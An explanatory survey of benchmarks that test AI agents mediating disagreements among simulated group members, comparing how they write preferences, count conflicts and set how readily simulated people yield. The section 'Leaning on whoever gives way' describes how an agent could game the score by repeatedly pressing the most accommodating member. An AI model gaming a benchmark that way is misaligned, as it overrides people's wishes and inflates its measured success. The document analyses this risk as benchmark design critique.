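# Benchmarks for AI agents that settle disagreements in simulated groups whose members can be persuaded to yield

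## What these benchmarks test and how one run goes

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it take actions, such as sending messages or searching for trains, read the results and choose its next step. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed rules for scoring the outcome. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first message to the score.

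A few benchmarks, most of them from 2025 and 2026, test whether an agent can settle disagreements in a group. The agent joins a conversation with several simulated members whose wishes clash, such as friends planning a holiday or a drug company and a health insurer negotiating a contract. Each member is played by another language model, which is given a role and a set of private preferences that the agent cannot see. Some members will compromise, meaning they drop or change a preference, if the agent asks them to. Much of the agent's work is deciding whom to ask and what to ask for.

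### Origins

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier operations research that treated group travel as a mathematical problem rather than a conversational one. In that work, a program receives each traveller's tastes as a list of numbers at the start, so it doesn't have to find out what anyone wants. It then searches for the route with the best result for the group. Some of these programs let the party split up for a while and meet again later, an idea that GroupTravelBench keeps and calls subgrouping.

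Benchmarks for language-model agents added conversation, but usually with a single user. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark about preferences that shift during a task, lists seven earlier tests of this kind, including τ-bench and UserBench. In all seven, the user leaves some preferences unstated, and those preferences don't change during the run. Single-user travel planning has also become easier for machines. Cheng and colleagues report pass rates above 97% on TravelPlanner, an early benchmark of this type, for methods that combine a language model with formal solvers.

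*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Mediation, the closest predecessor of the group benchmarks. In this task, two people in different cities want flights that arrive at about the same time. The assistant chats with each person separately. It can see their flight options and work calendars, but not their personal appointments or how much each meeting matters to them. It proposes a pair of flights, and the run ends when both people accept. The researchers generated the preferences with a program, so they could score the chosen pair on a scale from the worst possible pair to the best.

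A traveller in that task could accept a flight that clashed with a meeting, but the meeting kept its weight, so the score fell. In GroupTravelBench, by contrast, when a simulated member yields, the record used for scoring changes too.

### Why researchers simulate the group

Testing agents with real groups is expensive. Lin and colleagues recruited 13 people to work with GPT-3, collected 77 conversations across three tasks, and described this kind of evaluation as "expensive and frustrating" for the people involved. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies of AI mediation had to recruit thousands of people to play the disputants. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied AI facilitators in live groups of three. They needed 432 participants to gather conversations under their first, hand-written facilitators, and another 154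 groups to test a single new one.

A benchmark that used people as group members would have to repeat their sessions for every model it tests. GroupTravelBench contains 650 tasks with a total of 2,748 members who hold preferences, and Cheng and colleagues run each task three times. If people played these members, testing one model would take 8,244 individual sessions.

Simulation also lets every agent start with the same group, whereas real friends who had already argued about a trip would remember that argument when the next agent was tested. In GroupTravelBench, the simulated members run at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, and the agent's searches draw on a store of about 250,000 recorded results. Conversations still diverge because different agents ask different questions.

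For scoring, the main reason to simulate the group is that the builders write each member's preferences, so they know what everyone wants. Real travellers hedge, and their discussions take place in private chats. Lin and colleagues gave their human players invented preferences so that they could judge the decision objectively.

These benchmarks depend on the simulated people behaving enough like real ones. Liu, Kuo and colleagues doubt that they do, and criticise earlier large simulations for failing to reflect real human dynamics.

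### One run with three friends

In an invented run that follows the rules of GroupTravelBench, Mei, Jun and Lan want to spend three days in Xi'an. The agent receives the destination, the dates, the departure city and a description of the group, but not the friends' **original preferences**. The builders have already set these out in one table per person, with a strength attached to each entry. Mei must see the City Wall, Jun refuses to go there, and Lan will not spend more than 1,800 yuan.

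Each friend begins with a prepared message that reveals one to three wishes. Mei says the City Wall is a must, Jun would like to take the train, and Lan mentions dumplings. After that, they are instructed not to volunteer preferences unless a proposal violates something they feel strongly about, so the agent has to ask them one at a time. It asks Lan what she can spend, and she gives a figure. It asks Jun whether there is anywhere he would rather not go, and he firmly rules out the City Wall. The agent has now found a preference conflict, in which one member wants something that another does not.

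Between questions, the agent uses its search tools to look up trains, hotels and opening hours. It also has to choose how to handle the wall. It could leave the visit out, ask somebody to yield, or send Jun somewhere else that morning, which is subgrouping and carries a penalty.

The agent asks Jun whether he could accept a visit. The builders have marked Jun as willing to yield, so the model playing him agrees in a few ordinary words and adds a line of machine-readable text. The benchmark's software checks that the agent had just addressed Jun, deletes the refusal from a working copy of his table, and removes the extra line before the agent can see it. The working copy holds Jun's **effective preferences**. The agent sees only his ordinary words, and from them it must recognise that he has given way and correct its own notes about him, the **inferred preferences**.

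| Record | Who or what writes it | Jun's entry for the City Wall at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | The builders, before the run | Refuses to visit |
| Effective preferences | The software, after each accepted compromise | None |
| Inferred preferences | The agent, from the conversation | None, if the agent understood his answer |

When the agent has enough information, it writes a full itinerary with times, costs and who is taking part in each activity. The conversation then ends, and the friends cannot object or ask for changes.

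The software then scores the itinerary against the effective preferences. If Jun had held firm, a joint visit to the wall would have earned two points for Mei and lost two for Jun. Because Jun dropped his refusal, Mei still gains two points and he loses none. The average across the three friends is two-thirds of a point higher than if the agent had skipped the wall or taken everyone there against Jun's wishes. A further check compares the agent's notes with the effective preferences to see how much the agent learned.

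### Agents that decide and agents that only speak

In GroupTravelBench, the agent mediates and then decides. Cheng and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Alibaba's mapping arm released the benchmark in May 2026. Its tasks cover groups of two to six people on trips of two to seven days within China, and use real places, ticket prices and anonymised user profiles. About 77% of the tasks contain at least one preference conflict, and the average task has 7.5. Each member can agree to at most two compromises in a run.

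This arrangement makes the outcome easy to check. The plan is a structured document and the preferences are on file, so software can work out which wishes the plan meets and whether the timetable is possible. The arrangement is less informative about consent, because nobody in the group has to approve the plan. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant would revise it as people reacted. It is also hard to isolate the value of the mediation, because an agent can write a plan without asking anyone to yield. A low score for the group may reflect poor questions, poor handling of a conflict or poor planning.

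*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) also gives the agent the power to act for several people. It tests voice assistants that serve a group over one audio channel. In one example, a family driving to the airport must arrive by ten o'clock. A child asks for a detour to a park, and the assistant has to check the new route and get the parent's approval. About half of the 100 basic scenarios require the assistant to change something in a working system, such as a flight booking, and the rest involve speech alone. A run succeeds only if every user's goal is met and every privacy rule is followed, so serving one user well cannot make up for failing another. The disagreements are largely about who has the authority to approve a request, so μ-Bench is similar to GroupTravelBench and does not test persuasion directly.

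*Worse Together* (October 2026) offers some support for having one agent serve everybody. It compares a single coordinator with teams in which each user has a separate agent, across 77 scenarios involving shared resources such as a clinic's calendar. The teams produced worse group outcomes in all four settings. When the task was a shared order or booking, the coordinator fulfilled a targeted user request about twice as often as the teams did.

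ProMediate and SoCRATES take the decision away from the agent. It can only speak, and the parties have to reach agreement among themselves.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapts six cases from the teaching materials of Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. Each case has several parties and topics, and every party begins with a ranking of the options on each topic. At each turn the agent decides whether to step in. If it does, no simulated party speaks that turn; if it stays silent, the party with the strongest motivation to speak goes next. All the parties in a run share a conflict mode, a negotiating style such as competing or accommodating, which determines how willing they are to yield. The conversations are long, and a single run takes one to three hours.

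SoCRATES, from June 2026, draws on a wider range of disputes. Yun and colleagues used AI agents to find real public conflicts on the web and rewrite them as scenarios in eight domains, including healthcare, law and international affairs. They kept the 40 scenarios that the simulated parties failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator. They varied the conditions one at a time, for example by adding a third party or making the disputants more emotional. The mediator sees the background, the topics and the conversation, but not a party's private stance or priorities. A run ends when everyone signals agreement, when somebody walks out, or after 100 turns.

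*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is the newest benchmark of this kind. It contains 972 legal disputes reconstructed from published books of mediation cases, covering quarrels between neighbours, labour claims and family matters. Language models play the parties. Each party is always in one of four ordered behaviour states, and one measure is how far the parties move along that order between the start and end of the conversation.

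An agent's influence is easier to measure when the agent has no power to decide. Yun and colleagues run each dispute with and without a mediator, and attribute the difference in final agreement to the mediator. Liu and colleagues also include runs without an agent in ProMediate. Researchers can also track agreement turn by turn to see whether the agent stepped in at a useful moment. GroupTravelBench has no equivalent comparison because a run without the agent would produce no plan.

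Agreement is a weak measure of a settlement's quality, because parties can agree on terms that serve one of them badly. Yun and colleagues list among their limitations that their main outcome, consensus, does not measure the parties' satisfaction, the fairness of the process or the repair of trust.

### Leaning on whoever gives way

An agent that can persuade members to yield can score well by pressing whoever gives way. In the Xi'an run, the gain depended on Jun saying yes, not on whether the request was reasonable. An agent that noticed how easily he agreed could ask him to yield in the next conflict too, and each refusal he dropped would leave the plan one less way to lose points. Similarly, a mediator that only speaks can press the most accommodating party until that party gives in, and measured agreement will rise just as it would after a balanced exchange of concessions.

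Simulated groups can reach agreement even when some members are dissatisfied with the result. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) had groups of three simulated travellers propose itineraries and vote on them without a mediator. When their preferences conflicted, 94% of the meetings still ended in consensus. A language model then rated how satisfied each traveller would be, and 11.3% of the travellers in these groups scored four or less out of ten, compared with 0.7% in groups whose preferences were aligned. In one meeting, the others repeatedly voted down the proposals of one traveller, Elena, and one of them urged her to wrap things up. She agreed to an itinerary for which her satisfaction was rated three out of ten, but a measure of consensus would still count the meeting as a success.

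Cheng and colleagues limited each member to two compromises to stop agents from "asking the same amenable user to yield on everything". This restricts how often Jun can give way but does not measure how much he gave up. His effective preferences no longer contain the refusal, so a scorer would have to use his original preferences to measure that loss.

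## Writing the preferences, the conflicts and the rules of conversation

To measure what Jun gave up, a benchmark needs a record of what he wanted that software can compare with an itinerary. People rarely state their wishes that precisely. It is useful to know that a friend is "not that keen on crowds", but no program could decide with certainty whether a plan respects that. Benchmark builders therefore write preferences more rigidly than people hold them, then instruct a language model to express them in everyday speech.

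### Preferences that software can check

In GroupTravelBench, most entries in a member's table belong to one of four tiers. *Must* and *prefer* mark strong and mild wishes, and *reject* and *avoid* mark strong and mild objections. A plan earns points for granting a wish and loses points for including something a member objects to. Leaving either out does not affect the score. Cheng and colleagues reason that granting a wish is a bonus, while going against an objection is a failure.

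Entries for the whole trip cover transport, types of hotel, a personal budget, and the number of attractions and active hours a member will accept in a day. Entries for a single city cover attractions and food. For attractions, the firm tiers list particular places, while the mild tiers list categories, such as museums. Cheng and colleagues chose this split because people tend to insist on or refuse a few specific places and describe casual tastes more broadly.

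One published table belongs to a man spending a week in Haikou, Sanya and Wanning with two companions. He will spend at most 6,800 yuan, and his daily limits are four attractions and nine active hours. His other entries include:

| | Must | Prefer | Avoid | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Flight | None | Train | None |
| Hotels | No such tier | Comfort, budget | Luxury | No such tier |
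| Attractions in Haikou | 898 Art Village | Museums, parks | None | Lingshan Temple |
| Attractions in Wanning | M1 Coffee Fantasy Factory | Natural scenery | Temples | Mazu Temple |

He also refuses to visit a temple in Sanya, so an agent that has heard about two of these refusals should ask about the third.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote these tables. For each member, it received an anonymised profile of a real traveller and lists of real attractions and fares. It had to choose from the lists and give every member at least one dislike. Software then checked that the members' must-visit places existed and removed contradictions within each table. The finished benchmark has nearly 63,000 entries, about 23 per member.

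ProMediate expresses preferences as rankings of the options on each topic. In one case, a hospital committee must write a drug policy after two costly lawsuits. One topic is whether doctors should consult colleagues before prescribing outside their specialty. The physician's first choice is to change nothing, and the second is voluntary consultation. The strictest rule, which also covers borderline drugs, is marked unacceptable. The ranking doesn't show how strongly the physician prefers one option to another. The physician might barely mind moving from the first choice to the second but hate moving to the third. The ranking also doesn't show whether this topic matters more to the physician than, say, extra pharmacy staff.

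Rankings are also hard to use for scoring because negotiators invent new options. Liu and colleagues tried calculating agreement from each party's preferences over the listed options. They saw no clear trend, partly because the simulated parties kept suggesting intermediate terms that were not on the list. They instead had a language model infer each party's attitude from the conversation.

SoCRATES adds the missing priorities. It gives each party 100 points, spread unevenly over up to four topics, and a sentence or two on what the party wants for each topic. In one scenario, a hospital operator and a regulator argue over a closure. The topics are emergency care, investment in neighbouring hospitals, protection for staff, and accountability for services cut too early, which could include a public apology. Suppose the operator puts 50 points on investment and 10 on accountability, while the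 regulator does the reverse. A good mediator could discover this and suggest a trade.

The points measure how much a topic matters, but not how much each option is worth, so software cannot use them to calculate a settlement's value to a party. Yun and colleagues use them to steer behaviour, instructing parties to press harder on topics with many points and be flexible on the rest. But the agreement score weights every topic equally. In GroupTravelBench, the tiers determine both how a member talks and how the software scores the plan.

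### Planting conflicts and counting them

Cheng and colleagues copy some entries in the members' tables from one member to another and regenerate others, depending on how close the people are. If a model wrote every table separately, a married couple would have no more in common than two strangers, and if it copied one table for everybody, the group would have nothing to settle.

The 22 types of group include couples, three-generation families and college roommates. The first member of a group gets an entirely new table of preferences. A partner or close companion inherits that person's trip-wide entries and broad tastes, but gets new lists of named places and dishes. A friend with a similar travel style inherits only the trip-wide entries. Looser groups, such as roommates, have more members with entirely new tables. Children under eight join the trip without preferences.

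If Mei and Jun were a couple, they would share a budget, a choice of transport and a liking for museums. They could still disagree about the City Wall, but not about taking the train. Cheng and colleagues argue that close companions rarely disagree about transport or hotels, because they would not travel together if they did. They cite no study of real groups to support this, and many couples do argue about money.

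The instructions for writing preferences also make clashes more likely. They tell the model to favour a city's most popular attractions for both wishes and dislikes, so members' lists draw on the same famous places, and one member may refuse to visit a place that another considers a must-see.

This produces at least one conflict in 503 of the 650 tasks (77.4%). The number of conflicts per task varies widely, with an average of 7.52, a median of 4 and a maximum of 54. These figures depend heavily on the counting method. Software records a conflict whenever one member wants an item and another does not want it, whichever of the two strengths each preference has. For city-level entries, both preferences must concern the same city.

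The software counts every such pair of members separately. If three of six friends like hotpot and the other three would rather avoid it, the total rises by nine, although the group has only one decision to make. A few large groups can therefore pull the mean well above the median.

The method also treats mild clashes like serious ones. One member's slight fondness for seafood and another's slight reluctance count as much as a must-see that somebody refuses to visit. The agent can resolve the seafood clash by booking a different restaurant, and neither member's score falls. Many of the counted conflicts are of this kind:

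- Food is the most common source, with a clash in 56.2% of tasks. The published figures do not separate firm clashes from mild ones.
- Categories of attraction clash in 43.4% of tasks and hotels in 23.2%. These clashes are always mild, because neither field has a firm tier.
- Named attractions clash in 33.1% of tasks. These clashes are always firm.
- Transport clashes in 25.4% of tasks, but only five tasks have one member insisting on a mode that another refuses. Cheng and colleagues kept these rare so that the trips would remain possible.

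At least a third of the tasks therefore contain a firm clash, and the true share could be anywhere from there to 77.4%.

The count also misses some real disagreements. It excludes budgets and daily limits, so it leaves out a clash between Lan's 1,800 yuan budget and a friend's expensive plans. It also leaves out the conflict between two must-sees that cannot fit into the same afternoon. Because it matches only identical items, it would not register a clash between someone who insists on a particular temple and someone who dislikes temples in general.

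The average number of conflicts rises with difficulty, from 1.82 in easy tasks to 14.46 in hard ones. More than half of the easy tasks have none. Difficulty is based on group size, trip length and the number of cities. Hard tasks always involve five or six people, at least two cities and at least four days, so the agent has more people to question and a longer timetable to build, as well as more disagreements to settle. A lower score on hard tasks does not show which of these caused it.

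### Keeping only the disputes that stall

Yun and colleagues tested whether the simulated parties could settle each dispute by themselves, instead of counting clashes on paper. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties in three trial conversations without a mediator, and a scenario entered the benchmark only if all three ended in impasse. If any ended in a settlement, the search agent looked for another dispute, until each of the eight domains had five scenarios.

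Because of this filter, every scenario leaves a mediator something to do, and a mediator is less likely to be credited with an agreement that the parties would have reached anyway. GroupTravelBench has no such filter, and 147 of its tasks contain no conflict even by its own generous count. Those tasks still test questioning and planning but add little information about mediation.

The filter also creates a selection effect, because a dispute that fails three times may not always fail. Suppose the parties in one scenario would settle without help 30% of the time. The chance of three impasses in a row, which would admit the scenario to the benchmark, is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In a fourth conversation, the parties would still settle 30% of the time even if the mediator did nothing useful.

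This matters most for the scenarios in their original form, because Yun and colleagues say the filtering simulation also serves as the baseline. If they reused those conversations for scoring, they compared new mediated runs with unmediated runs chosen because they had failed. Some improvement would then appear even with a mediator that never spoke. The other 14 conditions change the scenario, so they need new unmediated runs that nobody selected for failure.

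The published scores fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. The benchmark's main measure is the share of the disagreement left in the unmediated run that a mediator closes. All eight mediators scored higher on the original scenarios than on average across all conditions. Qwen3-235B, for example, closed about 56% of that disagreement on the original scenarios and 31% overall. Yun and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder conditions, and they may well be right. Running the original scenarios again without a mediator would show how much of the difference comes from selection, but their stability check repeated the mediated runs.

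Keeping only failures has two further limits. Some of the 40 disputes may have no settlement that both sides could accept, so even a perfect mediator would look weak. The filter also removes disputes in which a mediator would do best to stay quiet. ProMediate shows the value of keeping such cases. When Liu and colleagues had the parties sidestep contentious topics, agreement rose more without a mediator than with either of the two mediators they tested.

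### What members reveal and how they say it

In GroupTravelBench, the opening message reveals one to three of about 23 entries. After that, a member mostly stays silent unless the agent asks something. Members may ask the agent for facts, such as a ticket price, but may not suggest plans or make small talk.

Cheng and colleagues imposed this silence so that the benchmark would measure the agent's skill at asking questions. If members volunteered everything, an agent that asked nothing would look well informed. The agent also has to choose its questions carefully. In a hard task with six members and three cities, the tables contain 33 fields per person, or 198 in all, though some are empty. The agent may address only one person per message and should ask about no more than three fields at a time, so covering every field would take 66 questions.

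Members also answer truthfully. They must give the exact names of places and dishes so that the software can match them, and if the agent asks about something their table does not cover, they say they have no preference. In SoCRATES, by contrast, Yun and colleagues instruct each party to pursue its interests "without telegraphing your strategy or priorities directly", so the mediator has to work out what matters to a party from what it keeps returning to. Real friends probably fall between the two. Someone may describe a mild wish as essential because insisting tends to work, but members in GroupTravelBench are not supposed to do this.

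Members are not allowed to quote the field names in their tables, such as "must_visit", so the agent can tell how strongly they feel only from their wording and tone. They speak firmly about a *must* or a *reject* and mildly about a *prefer* or an *avoid*, so "absolutely not" and "I'd rather not" lead to different entries in the agent's notes. This is meant to test whether the agent can judge the strength of a preference as well as its content.

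The test is easier because the agent's instructions list phrases that signal each tier, and many of the same phrases appear in the members' instructions. Both lists include "bottom line" for a firm wish and "try to avoid" for a mild dislike. An agent can therefore do well by matching phrases, which would be less reliable with a person who refuses politely or exaggerates.

### Turns, summaries and endings

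When the agent addresses a member in GroupTravelBench, that member speaks next. Otherwise, the participants take turns in a fixed rotation. Each question therefore has one clear recipient, and no member can dominate the discussion. The chat is shared, so Lan cannot tell the agent about her budget without Mei and Jun seeing it.

The agent must also stop to update its notes on everyone's preferences every three rounds in easy tasks, every four in medium tasks and every five in hard tasks. It then posts a message that addresses a conflict, asks for missing information or moves on to the plan. These pauses give the agent regular practice in tracking what people want, but they also help an agent that would otherwise lose track by making it review the conversation.

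The conversation can last for up to 15 rounds in an easy task, 20 in a medium one and 25 in a hard one. This limit grows more slowly than the group, so a pair in an easy task has 7.5 rounds per person, while six people in a hard task have about four each. The limit rarely seems to be the main constraint, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested used between 0.5 and 8.9 rounds on average.

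The ban on revising the final plan prevents the agent from learning everyone's preferences by submitting draft after draft and reading the complaints. But people often discover what they want by reacting to a draft, and a good travel organiser would make use of that. An agent in GroupTravelBench can do so only in a limited way, by suggesting ideas in the chat. Members will object to ideas that conflict with a firm preference, but they will not mention a mild dislike unless the agent asks.

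ProMediate gives the agent less control over who speaks. When the mediator stays silent, a model scores each party's private thoughts and picks the most motivated party to speak. Some parties can then talk a lot while others withdraw, as in real meetings, so the mediator has to notice who has gone quiet. This selection method also makes conversations vary more, and Liu and colleagues run each combination of scenario and negotiating style five times. Run length depends on the number of topics and parties.

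In SoCRATES, the parties speak in a fixed rotation, and the mediator can speak at every turn. Because every party gets a regular turn, the mediator does not need to draw out silent participants, so the test mainly measures when the mediator steps in and what it says. The conversation needs a limit of 100 turns because language models have no natural stopping point and may keep talking after they have agreed, or repeat the same points.

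### Members who cannot talk to one another

GroupTravelBench differs most from a real group chat in that its members may not address one another. They can read everyone's messages but may write only to the agent, and they may not withdraw a preference unless the agent asks them to. This means only the agent can persuade a member to yield. For example, Mei cannot explain to Jun why the City Wall matters to her, and Jun cannot decide, after hearing her, that he doesn't mind going.

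The restriction makes it easy to assign credit, because when Jun yields, no friend's argument could have changed his mind first. But it also rules out much of what a human mediator might do, such as asking Mei to make her own case, or noticing that Lan is already persuading Jun and not intervening.

In AI Tour Meeting, by Kikuta, the simulated travellers do talk to each other, which allowed the others to wear Elena down but also allowed members to help each other. In another meeting, after the group had rejected Noah's proposal twice, Leila proposed an itinerary on his behalf that included what he wanted. In GroupTravelBench, only the agent does that job.

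Speaking order also made a difference. Kikuta ran the same meetings three times, rotating the travellers through the three speaking positions. Position had no significant effect when the travellers' preferences were aligned, but when they conflicted, even partly, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. Later speakers may do better because they have already heard what the others object to. The fixed rotation in SoCRATES could favour some parties in the same way. GroupTravelBench avoids this problem because its members make no proposals, although the agent's choice of whom to question first may have its own effects.

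These meetings do not show how much the ban on conversation distorts a mediator's score, because they have no separate mediator and the travellers are language models too. A direct test would be to lift the ban in GroupTravelBench, rerun the same tasks and check whether the agents' ranking changed.

ProMediate and SoCRATES let the parties argue freely, so the parties can persuade each other, but individual concessions are harder to explain. If a party yields after hearing both an opponent's argument and a mediator's suggestion, comparing runs with and without a mediator cannot show whether the argument or the suggestion persuaded it.

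## Setting how readily each simulated person yields

Whether a simulated party accepts a suggestion depends partly on how the benchmark's builders have told it to respond. A language model playing Jun has no real objection to the City Wall, so it has no reason to hold out unless the builders write in some resistance. They can do this through the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, or with a formula that calculates each answer.

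How readily each simulated person yields affects what the benchmark measures. Some settings let a person yield just because the agent asked, while others require a good enough reason or offer, which demands more of a mediator.

### A yes/no flag for each member

In GroupTravelBench, each member has a flag that marks them as willing or unwilling to compromise and determines which of two instructions goes into their prompt. Cheng and colleagues instruct willing members to "tend to agree when the agent asks for a compromise" and unwilling members to decline politely but firmly when a request concerns a strong preference. The agent does not receive the flags, so it can find out who will yield only by asking.

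To set the flags, Cheng and colleagues listed every combination of members who might plausibly give way in each of the 22 types of group. Each task uses one combination from the list for its group type. The list for a three-generation family might include a case where the parents yield and the grandparents don't. This keeps implausible combinations out of the benchmark, but the researchers relied on their own judgement of what is plausible.

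The software overrides these patterns when a member wants a form of transport that doesn't run on the chosen route, and marks that member as willing to compromise. Otherwise, someone could insist on flying to a city with no flights, and no agent could talk them out of it. But the mark applies to all of that member's preferences, so they will also tend to give up other things they want, such as a visit to a must-see temple.

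The strength of a willing member's preference therefore has little bearing on the answer, because the instruction to agree is the same for any entry in the table the agent asks about, firm or mild. This can make a member's tone misleading. If Jun is willing to yield, the model playing him must still describe his refusal to visit the City Wall as absolute, then drop it when the agent asks. An agent that treats "absolutely not" as final will miss an available compromise.

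The instruction for unwilling members covers only strong preferences, so the model has to decide whether to give up a mild one.

Cheng and colleagues give the agent a simple template for its request. The agent names the conflict, states what the other person wants and asks whether the member can accept a proposed plan. The template has no place for any reason to accept the plan other than the conflict itself.

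### Conflict modes

ProMediate and SoCRATES use conflict modes instead of a flag. Both take them from the Thomas-Kilmann model, a widely used classification of how people handle conflict. It has five modes, which differ in how hard people pursue their own aims and how far they try to satisfy others. Both benchmarks use the same three, but describe them differently:

| Mode | ProMediate | SoCRATES |
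|---|---|---|
| Competing | Takes firm positions and puts its own interests first | Puts its own interests first |
| Avoiding | Sidesteps contentious topics and settles easier ones first | Withdraws from conflict |
| Accommodating | Is receptive to others and cooperates when necessary | Puts others' interests ahead of its own |

An accommodating party in SoCRATES should yield even against its own interests, while one in ProMediate only has to be open to cooperation. Avoiding parties also differ, since those in ProMediate still make progress on the easy topics. Results for the same mode therefore can't be compared directly across the two benchmarks.

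Liu and colleagues deliberately made the modes in ProMediate loose, so a party can change its style during the negotiation if it gives a reason and thinks the change will help it reach its goal. The prompt also describes every party, including competing ones, as "willing to make compromises and find a middle ground with others". A competing party is reluctant to yield, but a mediator may still be able to persuade it.

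SoCRATES combines the mode with other instructions that affect yielding. Yun and colleagues tell each party to seek the best possible outcome for itself, which is hard to reconcile with putting others first. They also tell parties to be flexible on topics with few points, so willingness to yield varies from topic to topic. In GroupTravelBench, by contrast, a member flagged as willing to yield is equally willing on everything.

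All the parties in a SoCRATES run share one mode, as in ProMediate, so a mediator in either benchmark never has to protect an accommodating party from a competing one, a common problem in real disputes. GroupTravelBench does mix willing and unwilling members.

It is unclear whether the mediator in SoCRATES can see the parties' mode. Yun and colleagues say they add the mode to the background, which the mediator can read, but their published prompts have a separate slot for the mode in the parties' instructions and none in the mediator's. If the mediator can see the mode, it doesn't need to work out from the conversation that it is dealing with competitors.

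AgentMediation, an earlier simulator of legal mediation that takes its cases from government databases, also varies the disputants' negotiating style. Yun and colleagues criticise both AgentMediation and ProMediate for varying little else. If a mediator failed in such a test, the results would not show whether it struggled with the parties' emotions or with a long history of grievances.

### Earlier simulations with styles and personalities

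Before language models could play the members of simulated groups, Nguyen, Ricci, Delic and Bridge gave members conflict styles in *Conflict Resolution in Group Decision Making* (2019), a simulation study related to software that recommends options to groups. Without a language model to interpret a word such as "accommodating", such a simulation has to express each style as a rule for calculating what a member does. The rule may be crude, but other researchers can read exactly what it does, whereas the effect of a conflict mode in a prompt depends on how the model interprets it.

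Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, used prompts to define two personalities, stubborn and suggestible. Each agent, played by GPT-3.5, started with a random number between 0 and 100. In every round, it saw the other agents' numbers and chose a new one, with the aim of getting everyone to the same number.

The mix of personalities largely determined the outcome:

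- When a stubborn agent met a suggestible one, the stubborn agent barely moved and the suggestible one gradually came to it.
- Two suggestible agents could swap numbers indefinitely, because each kept adopting the other's position.
- Two stubborn agents struggled to agree at all, although one sometimes gave way eventually.
- Ten suggestible agents usually agreed, because they moved towards the majority. With several stubborn agents in a group of ten, the group could split into two camps that would not move.

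No number was better than any other in this task, so the agents had no real grounds for arguing. The experiment shows how much a line about personality can determine who gives way, even when nobody has offered a good reason to.

Chen and colleagues also ran the task without assigning personalities. The agents most often moved to the average of everyone's numbers, a cooperative choice that nobody had told them to make. This suggests that a simulated person with no assigned personality is not neutral. ProMediate's medium difficulty level has no conflict mode, so its parties rely on whatever tendencies the model already has. Those tendencies may differ between models, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

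### Concession curves and hidden price limits

Numerical rules leave less to a model's interpretation. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings set out an influential family of them in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998). In their time-dependent rules, a negotiating program starts from an opening position and moves towards its reservation value, the worst terms it would accept, as a deadline approaches. In the simplest version, the share of the distance it has conceded by round *t* is:

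share conceded = (*t* / deadline)^(1/β)

The number β sets the shape of the curve. When β is below 1, the program concedes little until near the deadline. When it is above 1, the program makes most of its concession early.

Suppose Lan opens by saying she will spend 1,800 yuan but would go up to 2,600 if she had to, and the conversation lasts eight rounds. Under the rule, her spending limit in round *t* is 1,800 + 800 × (*t* / 8)^(1/β).

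| Round | Slow conceder (β = 0.5) | Fast conceder (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,850 yuan | 2,200 yuan |
| 4 | 2,000 yuan | 2,366 yuan |
| 6 | 2,250 yuan | 2,493 yuan |
| 8 | 2,600 yuan | 2,600 yuan |

If the agent proposes a trip costing 2,200 yuan, the simulated person who concedes quickly accepts it in round 2, and the one who concedes slowly accepts it in round 6. The benchmark's builders can reproduce these answers exactly, and they know the highest budget the agent could have obtained at any point. A language model could still put each answer into ordinary words.

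The weakness of this rule is that Lan's limit changes only with time. An agent that explained the costs carefully would get the same answer in round 6 as one that had spent five rounds on an unrelated topic, so a benchmark built on this rule would reward patience. Faratin and colleagues also described rules that imitate the other side's concessions, so that a program gives more when it receives more. These rules respond to the other negotiator's offers, but not to arguments.

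*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) uses a rule that depends on the offer. A language model acts as a seller and has up to five turns to negotiate the price of a fixed package of car options with one simulated buyer. The model receives broad facts about the buyer, such as age band, income band and main use for the car, but not the variables that determine the buyer's patience or how much the buyer will pay.

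In each round, the simulator calculates the buyer's willingness to pay, which is the highest price the buyer would accept at that moment:

willingness to pay = base value + value of the options + value of their appearance + value of brand and technology − fatigue + random variation

The result can never fall below $1,000. The simulator then subtracts the seller's price from it, and the buyer accepts if the difference is zero or more. If the difference is negative, the buyer may leave, reject the price or make a counter-offer. The size of the difference and the buyer's hidden traits affect the chance of leaving, and another trait influences the level of any counter-offer.

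Suppose a buyer's base value is $6,000, the three other sources of value add $4,200, fatigue subtracts $200 and the random variation is zero. The buyer will pay up to $10,000, so an offer of $9,600 succeeds and one of $10,500 does not. If fatigue rises to $500 in the next round and nothing else changes, the limit drops to $9,700. Delay can therefore hurt the seller, whereas under the 1998 curves it helps the other side.

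A deal alone doesn't show that the seller negotiated well, because the price also matters. The language models that Lei tested reached a deal in more than 99% of episodes, mostly by offering low prices, and the best of them made an average profit of only $6,749. A seller that acted at random made $6,572, and a simple program that lowered its price step by step made $14,774.

PrefBench still does not test persuasion in words, because the seller can only name a price, accept a counter-offer or walk away, and cannot explain why the package is worth more. There is also only one buyer, so the seller never has to decide whom in a group to ask.

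### Asking and persuading

These settings differ in what causes a person to yield:

| Setting | What causes the person to yield | Effect of a better argument |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | A request from the agent | Little or none |
| Conflict mode | The model's own judgement, influenced by the mode | Possibly some, but nobody has measured it |
| Time-dependent curve | The approach of the deadline | None |
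| Hidden price limit | A low enough price | None |

Two agents might both want Jun to visit the City Wall. One only asks whether he could accept a visit. The other finds out that he dislikes crowds, looks up the quietest hour and offers to go then. If a flag marks Jun as either willing or unwilling, both agents will probably get the answer that matches the flag.

The wording of a request could still have a small effect, because "tend to agree" leaves the model some discretion, but the quality of the argument hardly affects the outcome. GroupTravelBench mainly measures whether an agent notices a conflict and asks the right person to yield. These skills are useful, since many real disagreements last only because nobody has asked anyone to yield. The second agent's extra care may earn credit when a language model grades the conversation, but it hardly makes Jun more likely to agree.

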